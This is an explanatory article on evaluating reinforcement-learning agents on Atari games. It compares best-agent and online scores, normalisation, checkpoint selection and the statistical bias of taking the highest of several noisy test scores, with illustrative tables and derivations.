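# Best-Agent and Online Scores: Evaluating Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms over Many Games and Seeds

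## Background: Atari games, training runs and normalised scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it currently observes, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm is a procedure that improves the policy from experience. Since 2013, researchers have compared many of these algorithms on old Atari video games, where the reward is the points the agent scores.

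Researchers test an algorithm on dozens of games, usually training it several times on each from different random starts, and log its scores throughout training. This produces tens of thousands of numbers, which papers summarise in a few averages, medians and curves. There is more than one reasonable way to compute these summaries. Some papers report the highest score that any saved version of the agent reached (the best-agent score), while others report the score at each point during training (the online score). The same algorithms can rank differently under the two scores.

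### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) turned the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into a testbed. The software wraps an emulator of the console. It produces 60 frames per second of play, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and accepts 18 actions (nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed). The reward at each frame is normally the change in the player's score since the previous frame. An episode is one playthrough, from reset to game over, and its score is the sum of its rewards. Part of the attraction was that other people had designed the games for human players, so the designs were free of the experimenters' own bias.

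Bellemare and colleagues reported results on 55 games, but the set that later became standard has 57. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes the usual setup, in which one algorithm, with the same settings for every game, trains a separate network on each game's pixels. A result "on Atari" therefore consists of 57 separate results, one for each game.

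Agents usually train for 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*). Researchers have kept this figure because it allows comparison with the 2015 results of the deep Q-network (DQN), the first algorithm to reach human-level scores on a large share of these games. Some papers count decisions instead of frames. Agents commonly choose an action every fourth frame and repeat it in between, and at that rate 50 million decisions correspond to 200 million frames.

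Training is slow, even though an emulator runs far faster than the original console. Van Hasselt and colleagues needed about a week on one graphics processor (GPU) for each game. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that five repetitions on 50-odd games take more than 1,000 GPU days. Researchers therefore usually run three to ten repetitions. The amount of computing needed also limits who can take part. When Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2023) wrote *Atari-5*, 16 of the 17 algorithms with full 57-game results on the website Papers with Code came from Google or DeepMind.

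Recent papers still use much of this setup. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) covers all 57 games with five repetitions each. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the 200 million frames but uses only nine games. Five of the nine are a subset that Aitchison and colleagues chose because it predicts the median over the full set well.

### Runs, seeds and learning curves

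A run is one training of one algorithm on one game from one random start. The seed is the number that initialises the random-number generator, and it also labels the run. Agarwal and colleagues note that GPU computations can give slightly different results each time, so two runs with the same seed may diverge. A checkpoint is a copy of the agent's network saved at one point in a run. A run's learning curve plots score against frames played.

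Such a curve often swings up and down instead of climbing and then levelling off, because of how these agents learn. The DQN that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* is a network that estimates, for every possible action, the total reward that will follow, with distant rewards counting for less. After a move, training nudges the estimate towards the reward just received plus the network's own estimate for the best next move. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, so its estimates affect which data it sees. If that action is moving left, most of its new experience comes from the left side of the screen. A small change in the estimates can change which action ranks highest, and therefore which data the agent collects. Mnih and colleagues warn that such loops can trap the network in a poor policy or make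 its estimates diverge. To reduce the swings, they stored past moves and trained on random samples of them.

Using the value of the "best next move" also introduces a bias, because the network's estimates contain errors and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose that all m actions are equally good and that each estimate is off by an independent random amount, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which for 18 actions is 0.89, close to the largest possible error of 1. Training feeds this excess back into the next round of estimates. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN with six seeds on each of six games and compared the network's estimates with the rewards its policy collected. The estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly so, and in their plots the scores drop when the overestimation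 begins. Their variant, Double DQN, picks the action with one network and values it with an older copy, and it learned much more steadily. However, *Deep Double Q-learning* reports that Double DQN still overestimates in every game except Montezuma's Revenge.

Machado and colleagues report a severe collapse in the game Centipede. An older kind of algorithm with hand-designed visual features reached a high score early in training, then lost the policy that had earned it and never recovered it. DQN's best score was much lower, but DQN maintained it better. Which algorithm is better at Centipede therefore depends on when in training they are compared.

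### Exploration, random starts and sticky actions

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never learn how good the others are. The common solution is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with probability epsilon and otherwise takes that action. Mnih and colleagues lowered epsilon from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there, so one decision in ten was random for the rest of training.

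This is one reason for keeping two kinds of score. The training score is the average score of the episodes the agent plays while learning, random moves included. For the test score, researchers periodically pause training, freeze the network, usually lower epsilon, and let the agent play some episodes without learning from them. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) describes a typical schedule of 200 rounds, each with a million training frames followed by at least 500,000 test frames. Researchers seldom lower epsilon to zero in these tests. Machado and colleagues remark that on Atari games a policy with a little randomness tends to score higher than the same policy without any.

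Atari games contain almost no randomness, so the same actions from the same start lead to the same outcome. An agent can therefore in principle memorise a good sequence of button presses and ignore the screen. Machado and colleagues tested how well this works with the Brute, a program that keeps a tree of everything it has tried and follows the best path found so far, occasionally making a random move to look for a better one. After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix and 1,432 in Space Invaders, compared with 3,501 and 673 for DQN.

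Researchers have tried several ways to rule this out. With random no-op starts, the agent must do nothing for a random number of moves, typically up to 30, at the beginning of an episode. That changes the starting position, but everything afterwards remains predictable, and in Freeway the delay has no effect. Another method starts the agent from positions taken from a human's game. Scores then depend on the starting position, because a full game of Pong offers 21 points and a late start offers fewer.

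Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions instead. At every frame, the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action and ignoring the new one, so the intended action takes effect about a third of a frame late on average. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's scores changed little. It scored 3,123 in Asterix and 687 in Space Invaders, the latter slightly higher than before. Sticky actions at 0.25 remain in use, for instance in *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*.

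Other settings matter as much. Some researchers end a training episode when the player loses a life, others only at game over. Some stop an episode after 5 minutes of play and others after 30. In games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the longer limit alone multiplies the score by six. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, retrained Rainbow, a combination of six improvements to DQN, with sticky actions, all 18 actions available and no signal for lost lives. Measured against human world records, its median score over the games was 2.61%, compared with 4.20% using the scores from the original publication. The gap of 1.59 points is nearly as large as the 1.8 points that separated DQN from Rainbow when both trained under the same rules. Part of the gap comes from the scoring method, because the original scores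 belonged to the best policy found during training and the new ones were averages over 100 consecutive training episodes. Differences between scores from separate papers may therefore reflect settings and scoring methods more than algorithms.

### Human-normalised scores

Raw scores from different games do not add up to anything sensible. Pong runs from −21 to 21, while Chopper Command goes up to 999,900, as Fan (2021) points out in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*. An average over the two would be an average of Chopper Command. The standard remedy is to rescale each game with two fixed reference scores, one from an agent that presses buttons at random and one from a human player:

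human-normalised score = (score − random) / (human − random)

Random play then scores 0 and the reference human scores 1, or 100%. In Breakout, the random reference is 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5. The score table in *Agent57* (2020) lists 790.4 points for the DeepMind agent of the same name. Its normalised score is (790.4 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 788.7 / 28.8, or about 27.4, which means it beat random play by about 27 times as many points as the human did.

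That number is large in large part because the denominator is only 28.8. When the human reference is only slightly better than random play, ordinary progress produces enormous normalised scores. In James Bond, the random and human references are 29.0 and 302.8, a gap of 273.8 points. Agarwal and colleagues found two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, with normalised scores above 50 in this game, which takes a little over 13,700 points. In a plain average over their 55 games, a score of 50 in James Bond adds about 0.9, almost as much as human-level play in all 55 would.

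In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the random agent loses by 18.55 points on average and the human by 16.4, so one point on the scoreboard is worth 0.47 on the normalised scale. Bellemare and colleagues observed that the best of their simple policies in Double Dunk and Tennis was in effect not to play, which avoids losing any points. With the references that Aitchison and colleagues list, a score of zero normalises to 8.6 in Double Dunk and 1.5 in Tennis, both above the human score of 1.

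Pong's normalised scores are distorted in the other direction. The maximum score is 21 and the reference scores are −20.7 and 14.6, so no algorithm can get a normalised score above 1.18.

The human reference score has also changed over time. The first reference player, used by Bellemare and colleagues, was a beginner who had never touched an Atari 2600 and averaged 620 points in Asterix over five episodes. The human reference now used for that game is 8,503.3. DQN's 3,501 points, from the comparison with the Brute, give a normalised score of 9.7 with the beginner as the reference and 0.40 with the current one. The current reference is still far below the best human play. Toromanoff and colleagues normalised the human world records with the same formula and got a median of about 44.

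Sources even disagree about where the current numbers come from. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) attributes them to the professional players in a paper by Mnih and colleagues. Aitchison and colleagues took the same values for Breakout and James Bond from the Agent57 paper, and state that they differ from the professional scores that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. It is therefore safer to print the reference values used, since a citation alone may point to a different set.

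### What an experiment leaves behind

Once training is over, the record of an experiment is a long table. DeepMind's *DQN Zoo* (2020), a public collection of DQN and its descendants, includes a real one: a single file per algorithm, with columns for game and seed, covering 57 games and five seeds each. A few rows of such a table might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Game | Seed | Frames (millions) | Training score | Test score |
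|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Breakout | 1 | 2 | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| Breakout | 1 | 3 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Breakout | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Zaxxon | 5 | 200 | 9,240 | 10,115 |

Recording one row per million frames for 200 million frames, across 57 games and five seeds, gives 57,000 rows for one algorithm. Each row holds a training score and a test score, so the data form two tables of the same shape, both indexed by game, seed and time. Every entry is an average over episodes, sometimes very few. If episodes can last up to half an hour, or 108,000 frames, a test phase of 500,000 frames has room for only about five full-length episodes. Normalisation changes the units of an entry but not its game, seed or time. Reducing the two tables to a single number requires eliminating all three indices, and papers differ in how they do this and in what order.

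## How the best-agent score and the online score are computed

The two main protocols are the best-agent score, which keeps only the highest test score so far, and the online score, which keeps the whole sequence of scores over time. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) uses both, so its experiment is a good example of how each works.

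### The two protocols side by side

Dabney and colleagues introduced QR-DQN, a variant of DQN. Its network outputs 200 equally likely values for the total reward that will follow an action, instead of a single estimate. They trained it on the 57 games for 200 million frames each, with epsilon falling to 0.01 during training.

To find the best-agent score of a run, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train the agent for one million frames, then freeze learning.
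2. Let the frozen agent play for 500,000 frames. Each episode begins with up to 30 random no-ops, and epsilon is 0.001.
3. Record the average score over these episodes.
4. If this average is higher than every earlier one in the run, store it as the best so far.
5. Resume training, and repeat until the agent has trained for 200 million frames.

The number in store at the end is the run's best-agent score. If x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the successive test scores, the best-agent score after t test phases is

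Bₜ = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ).

The test phases add up to 100 million frames, half as many as training uses. The best score can come from any of the 200 phases, and the phase usually differs between games. Dabney and colleagues chose this protocol for their main table to make their results comparable with earlier papers.

For the online score, they plotted the average at every iteration, both for the test scores, using one seed per algorithm, and for the training scores, averaged over three seeds. They stress that the test curves involve no early stopping, which means halting a run, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, once its scores stop improving. If an agent got worse after 150 million frames, the curve went down. They showed the training scores as percentiles over the games, which a later section explains.

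The choice between best and online scores is therefore separate from the choice between test and training scores. An online curve can use either test or training scores, and some researchers have also taken the maximum of training scores.

Lowering epsilon for the tests makes random moves much rarer. At 15 decisions per second, an agent makes a random decision about every 7 seconds with epsilon at 0.01, and about every 67 seconds with epsilon at 0.001. A training score also comes from a network that keeps changing, so it describes a stretch of learning rather than a single checkpoint.

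### One run, several scores

Suppose a short run has ten test phases, with scores of 10, 30, 60, 90, 120, 100, 70, 80, 60 and 50. The agent improves quickly, peaks in the fifth phase and then loses more than half of its gain. The table shows four quantities after each phase.

| Test phase | Test score | Best so far | Mean of the last three | Mean so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | – | 10 |
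| 2 | 30 | 30 | – | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 47.5 |
| 5 | 120 | 120 | 90 | 62 |
| 6 | 100 | 120 | 103.3 | 68.3 |
| 7 | 70 | 120 | 96.7 | 68.6 |
| 8 | 80 | 120 | 83.3 | 70 |
| 9 | 60 | 120 | 70 | 68.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 120 | 63.3 | 67 |

At the end of the run, the best-agent score is 120. A researcher who tests only the last network gets 50. The final score, here an average over the last three phases, is 63.3, and the average over the whole run is 67. All four numbers correctly summarize the same run, and the largest is 2.4 times the smallest.

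The average over the whole run is the area under the learning curve divided by the length of the run, so papers often call it the area under the curve. Both this average and the best-agent score ignore the order of the scores, so only the scores taken at the end of training distinguish this run, which collapsed, from one that improved steadily. If the same ten scores had come in rising order, from 10 up to 120, the average would still be 67 and the best-agent score would still be 120, but the last score would be 120 instead of 50, and the mean of the last three would be 103.3 instead of 63.3.

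The "best so far" column can never go down. After each phase, the new value is the larger of the old value and the latest test score, so it either rises or stays where it is:

Bₜ₊₁ = max(Bₜ, xₜ₊₁) ≥ Bₜ.

From the fifth phase on, the column stays at 120 while the agent's actual score falls to 50. Another agent that reached 120 at the same time and held it to the end would produce the same column. The mean of such curves over seeds, or their median over games, cannot fall either. A flat stretch in a running-maximum plot can therefore come from a stable agent or from one whose score has dropped.

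### How the protocols developed

The first Atari benchmark used only the score after training. Bellemare and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, switched learning off, and averaged its score over 500 further episodes of at most five minutes each. They repeated this 30 times for each method. The blogger yobibyte (2017) gives these details in a comparison of Atari papers, *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain*. Machado and colleagues point out that counting training in episodes gave more data to agents that learned early, because better players survive longer in many games. Researchers have since moved to counting frames.

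For their 2015 DQN results, Mnih and colleagues tested the network at regular intervals during training. After training, they retested the checkpoint with the highest score and published the score from this final test. According to yobibyte, the final test consisted of 30 episodes of up to five minutes, with epsilon at 0.05 and up to 30 no-op frames at the start. Retesting matters because the highest of many noisy averages tends to be too high.

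In the same year, Nair and colleagues used a similar procedure for a version of DQN that trained on many machines in parallel. They made five runs per game, kept the best-performing network from each run, tested it again, and averaged the five results. They also introduced the starting positions taken from human play, recording 100 for each game. Van Hasselt and colleagues followed this procedure for Double DQN.

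Other researchers left out the second test. Dabney and colleagues describe a protocol in which the highest average is itself the reported score. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning via Moment Matching* (2020) explicitly defines the best score for a game the same way, as the highest evaluation score across all evaluation iterations. In the example run, this score is 120. A second test would instead give the fifth checkpoint's score in new episodes, which might be 105 or 125. Papers may use "best agent" for either number, so a reader has to check which one a paper means.

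Hester and colleagues (2017) took the maximum over windows of three million steps instead of single test phases. They reported the best window, averaged over four seeds, for an algorithm that learns partly from human demonstrations. yobibyte objected that they used the same scores to select the model and to report its result. The objection is sound, although a window contained 508 episodes on average, so luck affects its mean less than that of a test phase with a handful of long episodes. In the example run, the best window of three phases has a mean of 103.3, well below the best single phase and well above the last window.

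Machado and colleagues proposed removing the test phase. Researchers would instead report the average score over the last k training episodes, at the end of training and ideally at several earlier points. For their benchmark, they used the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. Because these points are fixed in advance, researchers cannot pick a favourable checkpoint afterwards.

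The amount of training that a window of 100 episodes covers, however, depends on how long the episodes last. If each episode lasts one minute, the window covers 360,000 frames. If each lasts 30 minutes, a common upper limit, the window covers 10.8 million frames, more than all the training up to the first of the four reporting points. Some researchers set the window in frames instead, which keeps its length the same in every game but lets the number of episodes vary.

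A best-agent score also depends on how many checkpoints there are to choose from. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) describes runs of only 10 million frames. Its procedure saves a checkpoint every million frames, tests the checkpoints after training, and then retests the best one. Each run therefore produces about ten checkpoints, compared with 200 in a run of standard length. Saving and testing twice as many raised apparent performance by about 10%, with no change to the learning algorithm. Part of that gain may be real, since more frequent checkpoints are more likely to capture a fluctuating agent when it is performing well, and part may be luck from having more scores to choose from, which the next section examines. Two best-agent scores are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of checkpoints.

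### The maximum of a median

With many games, the order of operations also matters. Wang, Bapst and colleagues (2016) introduced the ACER algorithm in *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* and summarised its results on 57 games in three steps. They first averaged each game's human-normalised score over the most recent million frames. They then took the median over the 57 games at that point in training. Finally, they plotted the highest median reached so far.

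This is a running maximum, so their curves cannot fall. It is nevertheless a different quantity from the median best-agent score that other papers put in their tables. If x(g, t) is the score in game g at time t, the two are

- maximum of the median: maxₜ median_g x(g, t)
- median of the per-game maxima: median_g maxₜ x(g, t)

An invented example with three games and three points in training shows how far apart the best-agent score and the online score can be. All scores are percentages of the human reference.

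| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Highest in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 90 | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Game B | 30 | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| Game C | 40 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Median over games | 40 | 40 | 40 | 90 |

The median over games is 40 at all three times, so the maximum of the median is 40. Each game has a best score of 90, so the median of the maxima is 90. The agents never reached 90 in more than one of the three games at the same point in training.

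The maximum of the median cannot exceed the median of the maxima. At any time, the score in each game is at most that game's maximum. Raising scores cannot lower the median, so the median at that time is at most the median of the maxima. This includes the time at which the median peaks. The two are equal if all games peak at the same time, but they can differ otherwise.

The method of Wang and colleagues is equivalent to stopping training in all 57 games at the same frame, the one with the best median. In the usual best-agent table, each game is stopped at its own best moment. Wang and colleagues also used scores from training, so their curves differ from such a table in the kind of score as well as in the order of operations. The end of an ACER curve and the median from a best-agent table are therefore different statistics, and comparing them favours the table.

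### What Rainbow, Dopamine and DQN Zoo record

*Rainbow* (2017), which introduced the agent of that name, reports three kinds of score. Its learning curves show online scores, plotted as the median test score over 57 games. The agent is tested for 500,000 frames after every million steps, and the curves are smoothed with a moving average over five points.

Its headline results come from a separate procedure at the end of training, so they are not points on the learning curve. The best snapshot for each game went through two new tests, one with random no-ops and one with starting positions from human play. The median was 223% of the human reference with no-ops and 153% with human starts.

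The third kind of score is the area under the learning curve. *Rainbow* uses it to measure how much each of the agent's six components contributes. For each game, the paper compares the full agent's average score over the whole learning run with the averages of versions that lack one component. It expresses the differences relative to Rainbow and DQN, and leaves out the two games in which DQN did better than Rainbow. A component that speeds up early learning can look valuable on this measure even if the agent without it catches up by the end.

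Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) released Dopamine, a software framework for training reinforcement-learning agents, along with logs of five runs per agent on 60 games. The framework has two schedules. One records only the average training score in each iteration, and the other adds test phases in which learning stops. An iteration lasts a set number of frames, plus any needed to finish the last episode.

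Castro and colleagues compared training and test scores over five runs, found little difference, and concluded that training curves are enough. They set epsilon to 0.01 in training and 0.001 in tests, and the result may not hold when agents explore more. Google notes on the web page for Dopamine's baseline results that DQN performs much better when it trains with 1% random actions than with the original 10%. The similarity between training and test scores also doesn't show that the best test score will be close to the last one.

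The plots in DeepMind's DQN Zoo show online test scores. Each point is the average score in a periodic test phase, where episodes start with up to 30 no-ops and last at most 30 minutes. No checkpoints are selected. A ten-point moving average makes the curves easier to read, but it also lowers short peaks. In the example run, averaging over ten phases would reduce the entire curve to a single value of 67 and hide the peak of 120. The highest point of a smoothed curve therefore cannot be used as the best-agent score.

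The files behind the plots still contain the scores from every test phase, so other researchers can compute the summary they need. Lhéritier and Bondoux (2022) did so in *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, which evaluates a new variant of QR-DQN. They plotted online training scores for four games, averaged over three seeds. For all 57 games, they gave a table of median best scores under the best-agent protocol and computed the older algorithms' entries from the DQN Zoo files.

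Such files hold scores but not networks, so researchers cannot use them to retest the best checkpoint. Dopamine saves networks during training, but it keeps only those from the last few iterations to save disk space. A researcher who wants to retest a checkpoint from the middle of a run has to arrange beforehand to keep it.

### Selecting a checkpoint as part of the method

In all these protocols, the researcher picks the best checkpoint using test results that are not available to the algorithm. An algorithm can also pick the checkpoint itself. *For SALE* (2023) describes an algorithm that stores a copy of its policy and periodically assesses the current policy over a few training episodes. If the current policy does better, it replaces the stored copy. The comparison uses the lowest score in the assessment episodes instead of the average, which favours policies that perform consistently.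 Using the lowest score also saves time, because the assessment can end as soon as one episode scores below the stored policy's minimum.

The episodes that the algorithm uses to select a policy count as part of its training experience, and researchers test the stored policy on other episodes, which had no influence on the choice. If researchers test the stored policy at regular intervals, they get an online curve for an agent that keeps its best checkpoint. Unlike a running maximum, this curve can fall, because every point comes from new episodes and because the algorithm may replace a good policy with a worse one by mistake.

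Work outside Atari also separates choosing a checkpoint from evaluating it. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) reports testing a model before training and after 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 iterations, all on a development set named Dev-150. The checkpoint from iteration 100 had the highest share of outputs that rendered successfully and the best results on four other measures. The researchers selected this checkpoint before running the final evaluation on a different set, Final-945, which they used for nothing else. They reported the scores of all the checkpoints to analyze how training progressed. In Atari, where each network learns a single game, a new batch of episodes replaces the second set.

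## Why the best checkpoint scores higher

A run's best-agent score is nearly always higher than its training score at the end of the run, for four possible reasons. The agent may have been better earlier in the run. The highest test score is partly due to luck. Agents make fewer random moves in tests than in training. Finally, the training score is an average over a period in which the network was changing, so it can lag behind the network's current performance.

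### Splitting the gap into four parts

Call the average that a checkpoint would reach over endlessly many episodes its true score. Let μ(t) be the true score of checkpoint t with the test epsilon, and ν(t) its true score with the training epsilon. If checkpoint c got the highest test score, x(c), checkpoint T is the last one, and y is the training score at the end of the run, then

x(c) − y = [x(c) − μ(c)] + [μ(c) − μ(T)] + [μ(T) − ν(T)] + [ν(T) − y].

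The equation always holds, because each μ and ν on the right appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the example run of the previous section, the highest test score was 120. With invented values for the other quantities, the gap might split like this:

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the highest test score | 120 − 110 | 10 |
| Real decline since that checkpoint | 110 − 55 | 55 |
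| Less exploration in tests | 55 − 52 | 3 |
| Lag of the training average | 52 − 58 | −6 |
| Total | 120 − 58 | 62 |

The lag is negative here because the agent was getting worse and the training average still included episodes from earlier, better networks. In a run that is still improving, the lag widens the gap. If the score rises steadily by d points per million frames, an average over the last w million frames is wd/2 points below the current level. A window of 100 half-hour episodes covers 10.8 million frames, so it lags by 5.4 million frames' worth of progress. For example, *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), a paper on learning from a fixed set of recorded data, reports an average test score of 75.0 for the final checkpoints and 73.1 for an average over several late ones. Neither score involves picking a favourable checkpoint.

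The effect of exploration depends on how far apart the training and test epsilons are. Castro and colleagues found little difference between training and test scores when epsilon was 0.01 in training and 0.001 in testing. But Agarwal and colleagues found that the code for DrQ, an algorithm for learning Atari games from little data, tested agents with epsilon at 0.05 instead of the standard 0.001, so they made a random decision about every 1.3 seconds instead of every 67. Less exploration doesn't always help, because a little randomness can raise scores on Atari.

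Real decline can happen quickly. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that in a typical setup such as DQN on Atari, a handful of learning updates changes the highest-valued action in a large fraction of states. Consecutive checkpoints in a standard run are a million frames apart, which allows far more updates than that. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) describes even sharper swings in agents that learn by copying demonstrations, where the reward could change by more than half of the maximum between single training steps. Every test used the same 20 starting conditions, so lucky starts can't explain the swings.

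This also means that testing once every million frames can miss the best network of a run. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) found that on simulated control tasks, both the last policy and the best of the periodically tested ones can fall well short of the best policy the agent had during training. A best-agent score can therefore overstate its checkpoint's true score and still be lower than the true score of some network that nobody tested.

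### The highest of several noisy scores

Even if an agent neither improves nor declines, its highest test score will usually exceed its true score. Suppose a run has K checkpoints and each test score x(t) is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the test it would average out to μ(t). The highest of the K scores is at least as large as the score of any particular checkpoint j:

maxₜ x(t) ≥ x(j).

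Taking the expectation (the long-run average, written E) of both sides gives E[maxₜ x(t)] ≥ μ(j). This is true for every j, including the checkpoint with the highest true score, so

E[maxₜ x(t)] ≥ maxₜ μ(t).

The difference between the two sides is the selection bias. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the errors or their independence. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) proves that the bias is zero only if the truly best checkpoint is certain to get the highest score. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) uses the same short argument, with the maximum taken over actions instead of checkpoints, to explain why DQN and its relatives overestimate the value of the best next action.

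To find out how large the bias is, assume that all K checkpoints are equally good and that their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. The probability that all K errors are below zs is Φ(z)ᴷ, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The expected value of the largest error is therefore

s ∫ z K φ(z) Φ(z)ᴷ⁻¹ dz.

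The middle column of the table comes from numerical integration. The right-hand column uses an upper bound that van Hasselt quotes, which holds for any distribution and equals s√(K − 1) when the standard deviations are equal.

| Number of checkpoints | Excess with normal errors | Upper bound for any errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54s | 3.00s |
| 20 | 1.87s | 4.36s |
| 200 | 2.75s | 14.1s |

With normal errors, the excess grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, and going from 10 to 20 adds only 0.33s. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* reported a gain of about 10% from doubling the number of checkpoints in this range. For luck alone to produce that gain, s would have to be about 30% of the score. The procedure in that paper also retests the chosen checkpoint, which removes this kind of luck, so most of the gain is probably real.

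If an agent's episode scores have standard deviation σ, its average score over a test of n independent episodes has error s = σ/√n. On Atari, a test phase lasts a fixed number of frames, so an agent that survives longer plays fewer episodes and gets a noisier average score.

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured this variation in *Let's Play Again*. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained agent play 100 games. For one algorithm, PPO2, the Breakout scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level, with a mean of 209.3 and a standard error of 3.2. If the standard error refers to all 1,000 games, single games have a standard deviation of about 101 points. With 100 games per test, s would be about 10 points, and the best of 200 equally good checkpoints would score about 28 points too high. With five games per test, s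 would be 45 points and the excess 124, more than half of the true score. These figures are rough because some of the variation is between seeds and the scores are not normally distributed. In Q*bert, another algorithm, A2C, had scores with two separate peaks, and its mean of 2,425.4 was among the least common scores.

This bias is largest when all the checkpoints are equally good. If some are weaker, raising their true scores to match the best would leave the true maximum unchanged and could only raise the expected highest test score. With two equally good checkpoints, the bias is 0.56s. If one is better by 2s, the bias falls to 0.05s, because the weaker one rarely gets the higher test score. A run that levels off early therefore has more bias than one that is still improving at the end, where only the last few checkpoints have a realistic chance of getting the highest test score.

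### How noise can reverse a ranking

Suppose two algorithms have learned all they can before the first test, so their true scores stay flat over 200 checkpoints. One has a true score of 100 and noisy tests, with s = 5. The other has a true score of 105 and steadier tests, with s = 1.

| | Noisy algorithm | Steady algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| True score at every checkpoint | 100 | 105 |
| Test error s | 5 | 1 |
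| Expected best-agent score | 113.7 | 107.7 |
| Expected mean of the last ten tests | 100 | 105 |

The best-agent score puts the worse algorithm ahead by 6 points. With only six checkpoints, the expected highest error is 1.27s, which is enough to put the noisy algorithm slightly ahead, at 106.3 against 106.27. Clary and colleagues warn of the same effect when researchers select among trained models. If some models' scores vary more than others', picking the highest score often picks the most variable model instead of the best one.

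Running more seeds makes the averages of 113.7 and 107.7 more precise but does not remove the selection bias. The highest of 200 normal errors has a standard deviation of only about 0.4s, so the noisy algorithm's best-agent scores would vary between runs by about 2 points, less than the 5-point error of a single test. The error bars across runs would therefore be narrow and make the wrong ranking look reliable. Adding more games doesn't remove the bias either, because it is positive in every game in which it occurs, while independent random errors partly cancel in an average over 57 games.

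Averaging over several checkpoints avoids the bias if the researchers fix the window in advance. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), which trains language models to carry out tasks, reports both a best checkpoint and an average over ten checkpoints. The window initially covers the last ten checkpoints of the run. If the last success rate in the window is more than 2% below the mean of the previous nine, the window moves back one checkpoint and the check repeats. This rule can exclude a late drop but never a late rise, so the average also involves some selection. If an agent's true success rate is constant, its test scores have s = 4 percentage points, and 2% means two percentage points, chance alone would move the window at least once in about one run out of three.

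### Correlation between checkpoints

The figure of 2.75s for 200 checkpoints assumes that their test errors are independent. Neighbouring checkpoints often have similar true scores, but that alone does not make their test errors similar. If each test uses new episodes, even two identical networks can score differently by chance.

Errors become correlated when researchers test every checkpoint on the same episodes. If the starting positions are easy, all the scores rise together. When the errors are normal and every pair has correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At 200 checkpoints, it falls from 2.75s to 1.94s with a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.87s with 0.9. The shared part of the error still raises or lowers all the run's scores by the same amount, but it doesn't change how the checkpoints rank.

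Sometimes only neighbouring checkpoints have correlated errors. In an extreme case, 200 checkpoints could form 20 blocks of ten, with the same error throughout each block. There would then be only 20 independent errors, so the expected excess would be 1.87s. The expected maximum would still be at least the highest true score, because the proof does not require independence. On Atari, the policy churn that Schaul and colleagues describe probably limits such correlations, since two networks that choose different actions soon reach different situations even from the same start.

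### Retesting the chosen checkpoint

Machado and colleagues recommend testing the best checkpoint a second time, independently, which Mnih and colleagues did for DQN in 2015. The new episodes played no part in choosing the checkpoint, so they are as likely to be unlucky as lucky, and on average the new score equals the checkpoint's true score. In the example with two algorithms, retests would average 100 and 105, so the better algorithm would again have the higher average.

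The retest also shows whether swings between checkpoints were real. Suppose the noisy algorithm's 200 test scores have a standard deviation of 5, but part of this comes from real differences between the networks. Let r be the standard deviation of the true scores and s that of the test errors, with r² + s² = 25. If both are normally distributed, the expected best-agent score is 113.7 for any such split. The share of the excess that remains after a retest is

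r² / (r² + s²).

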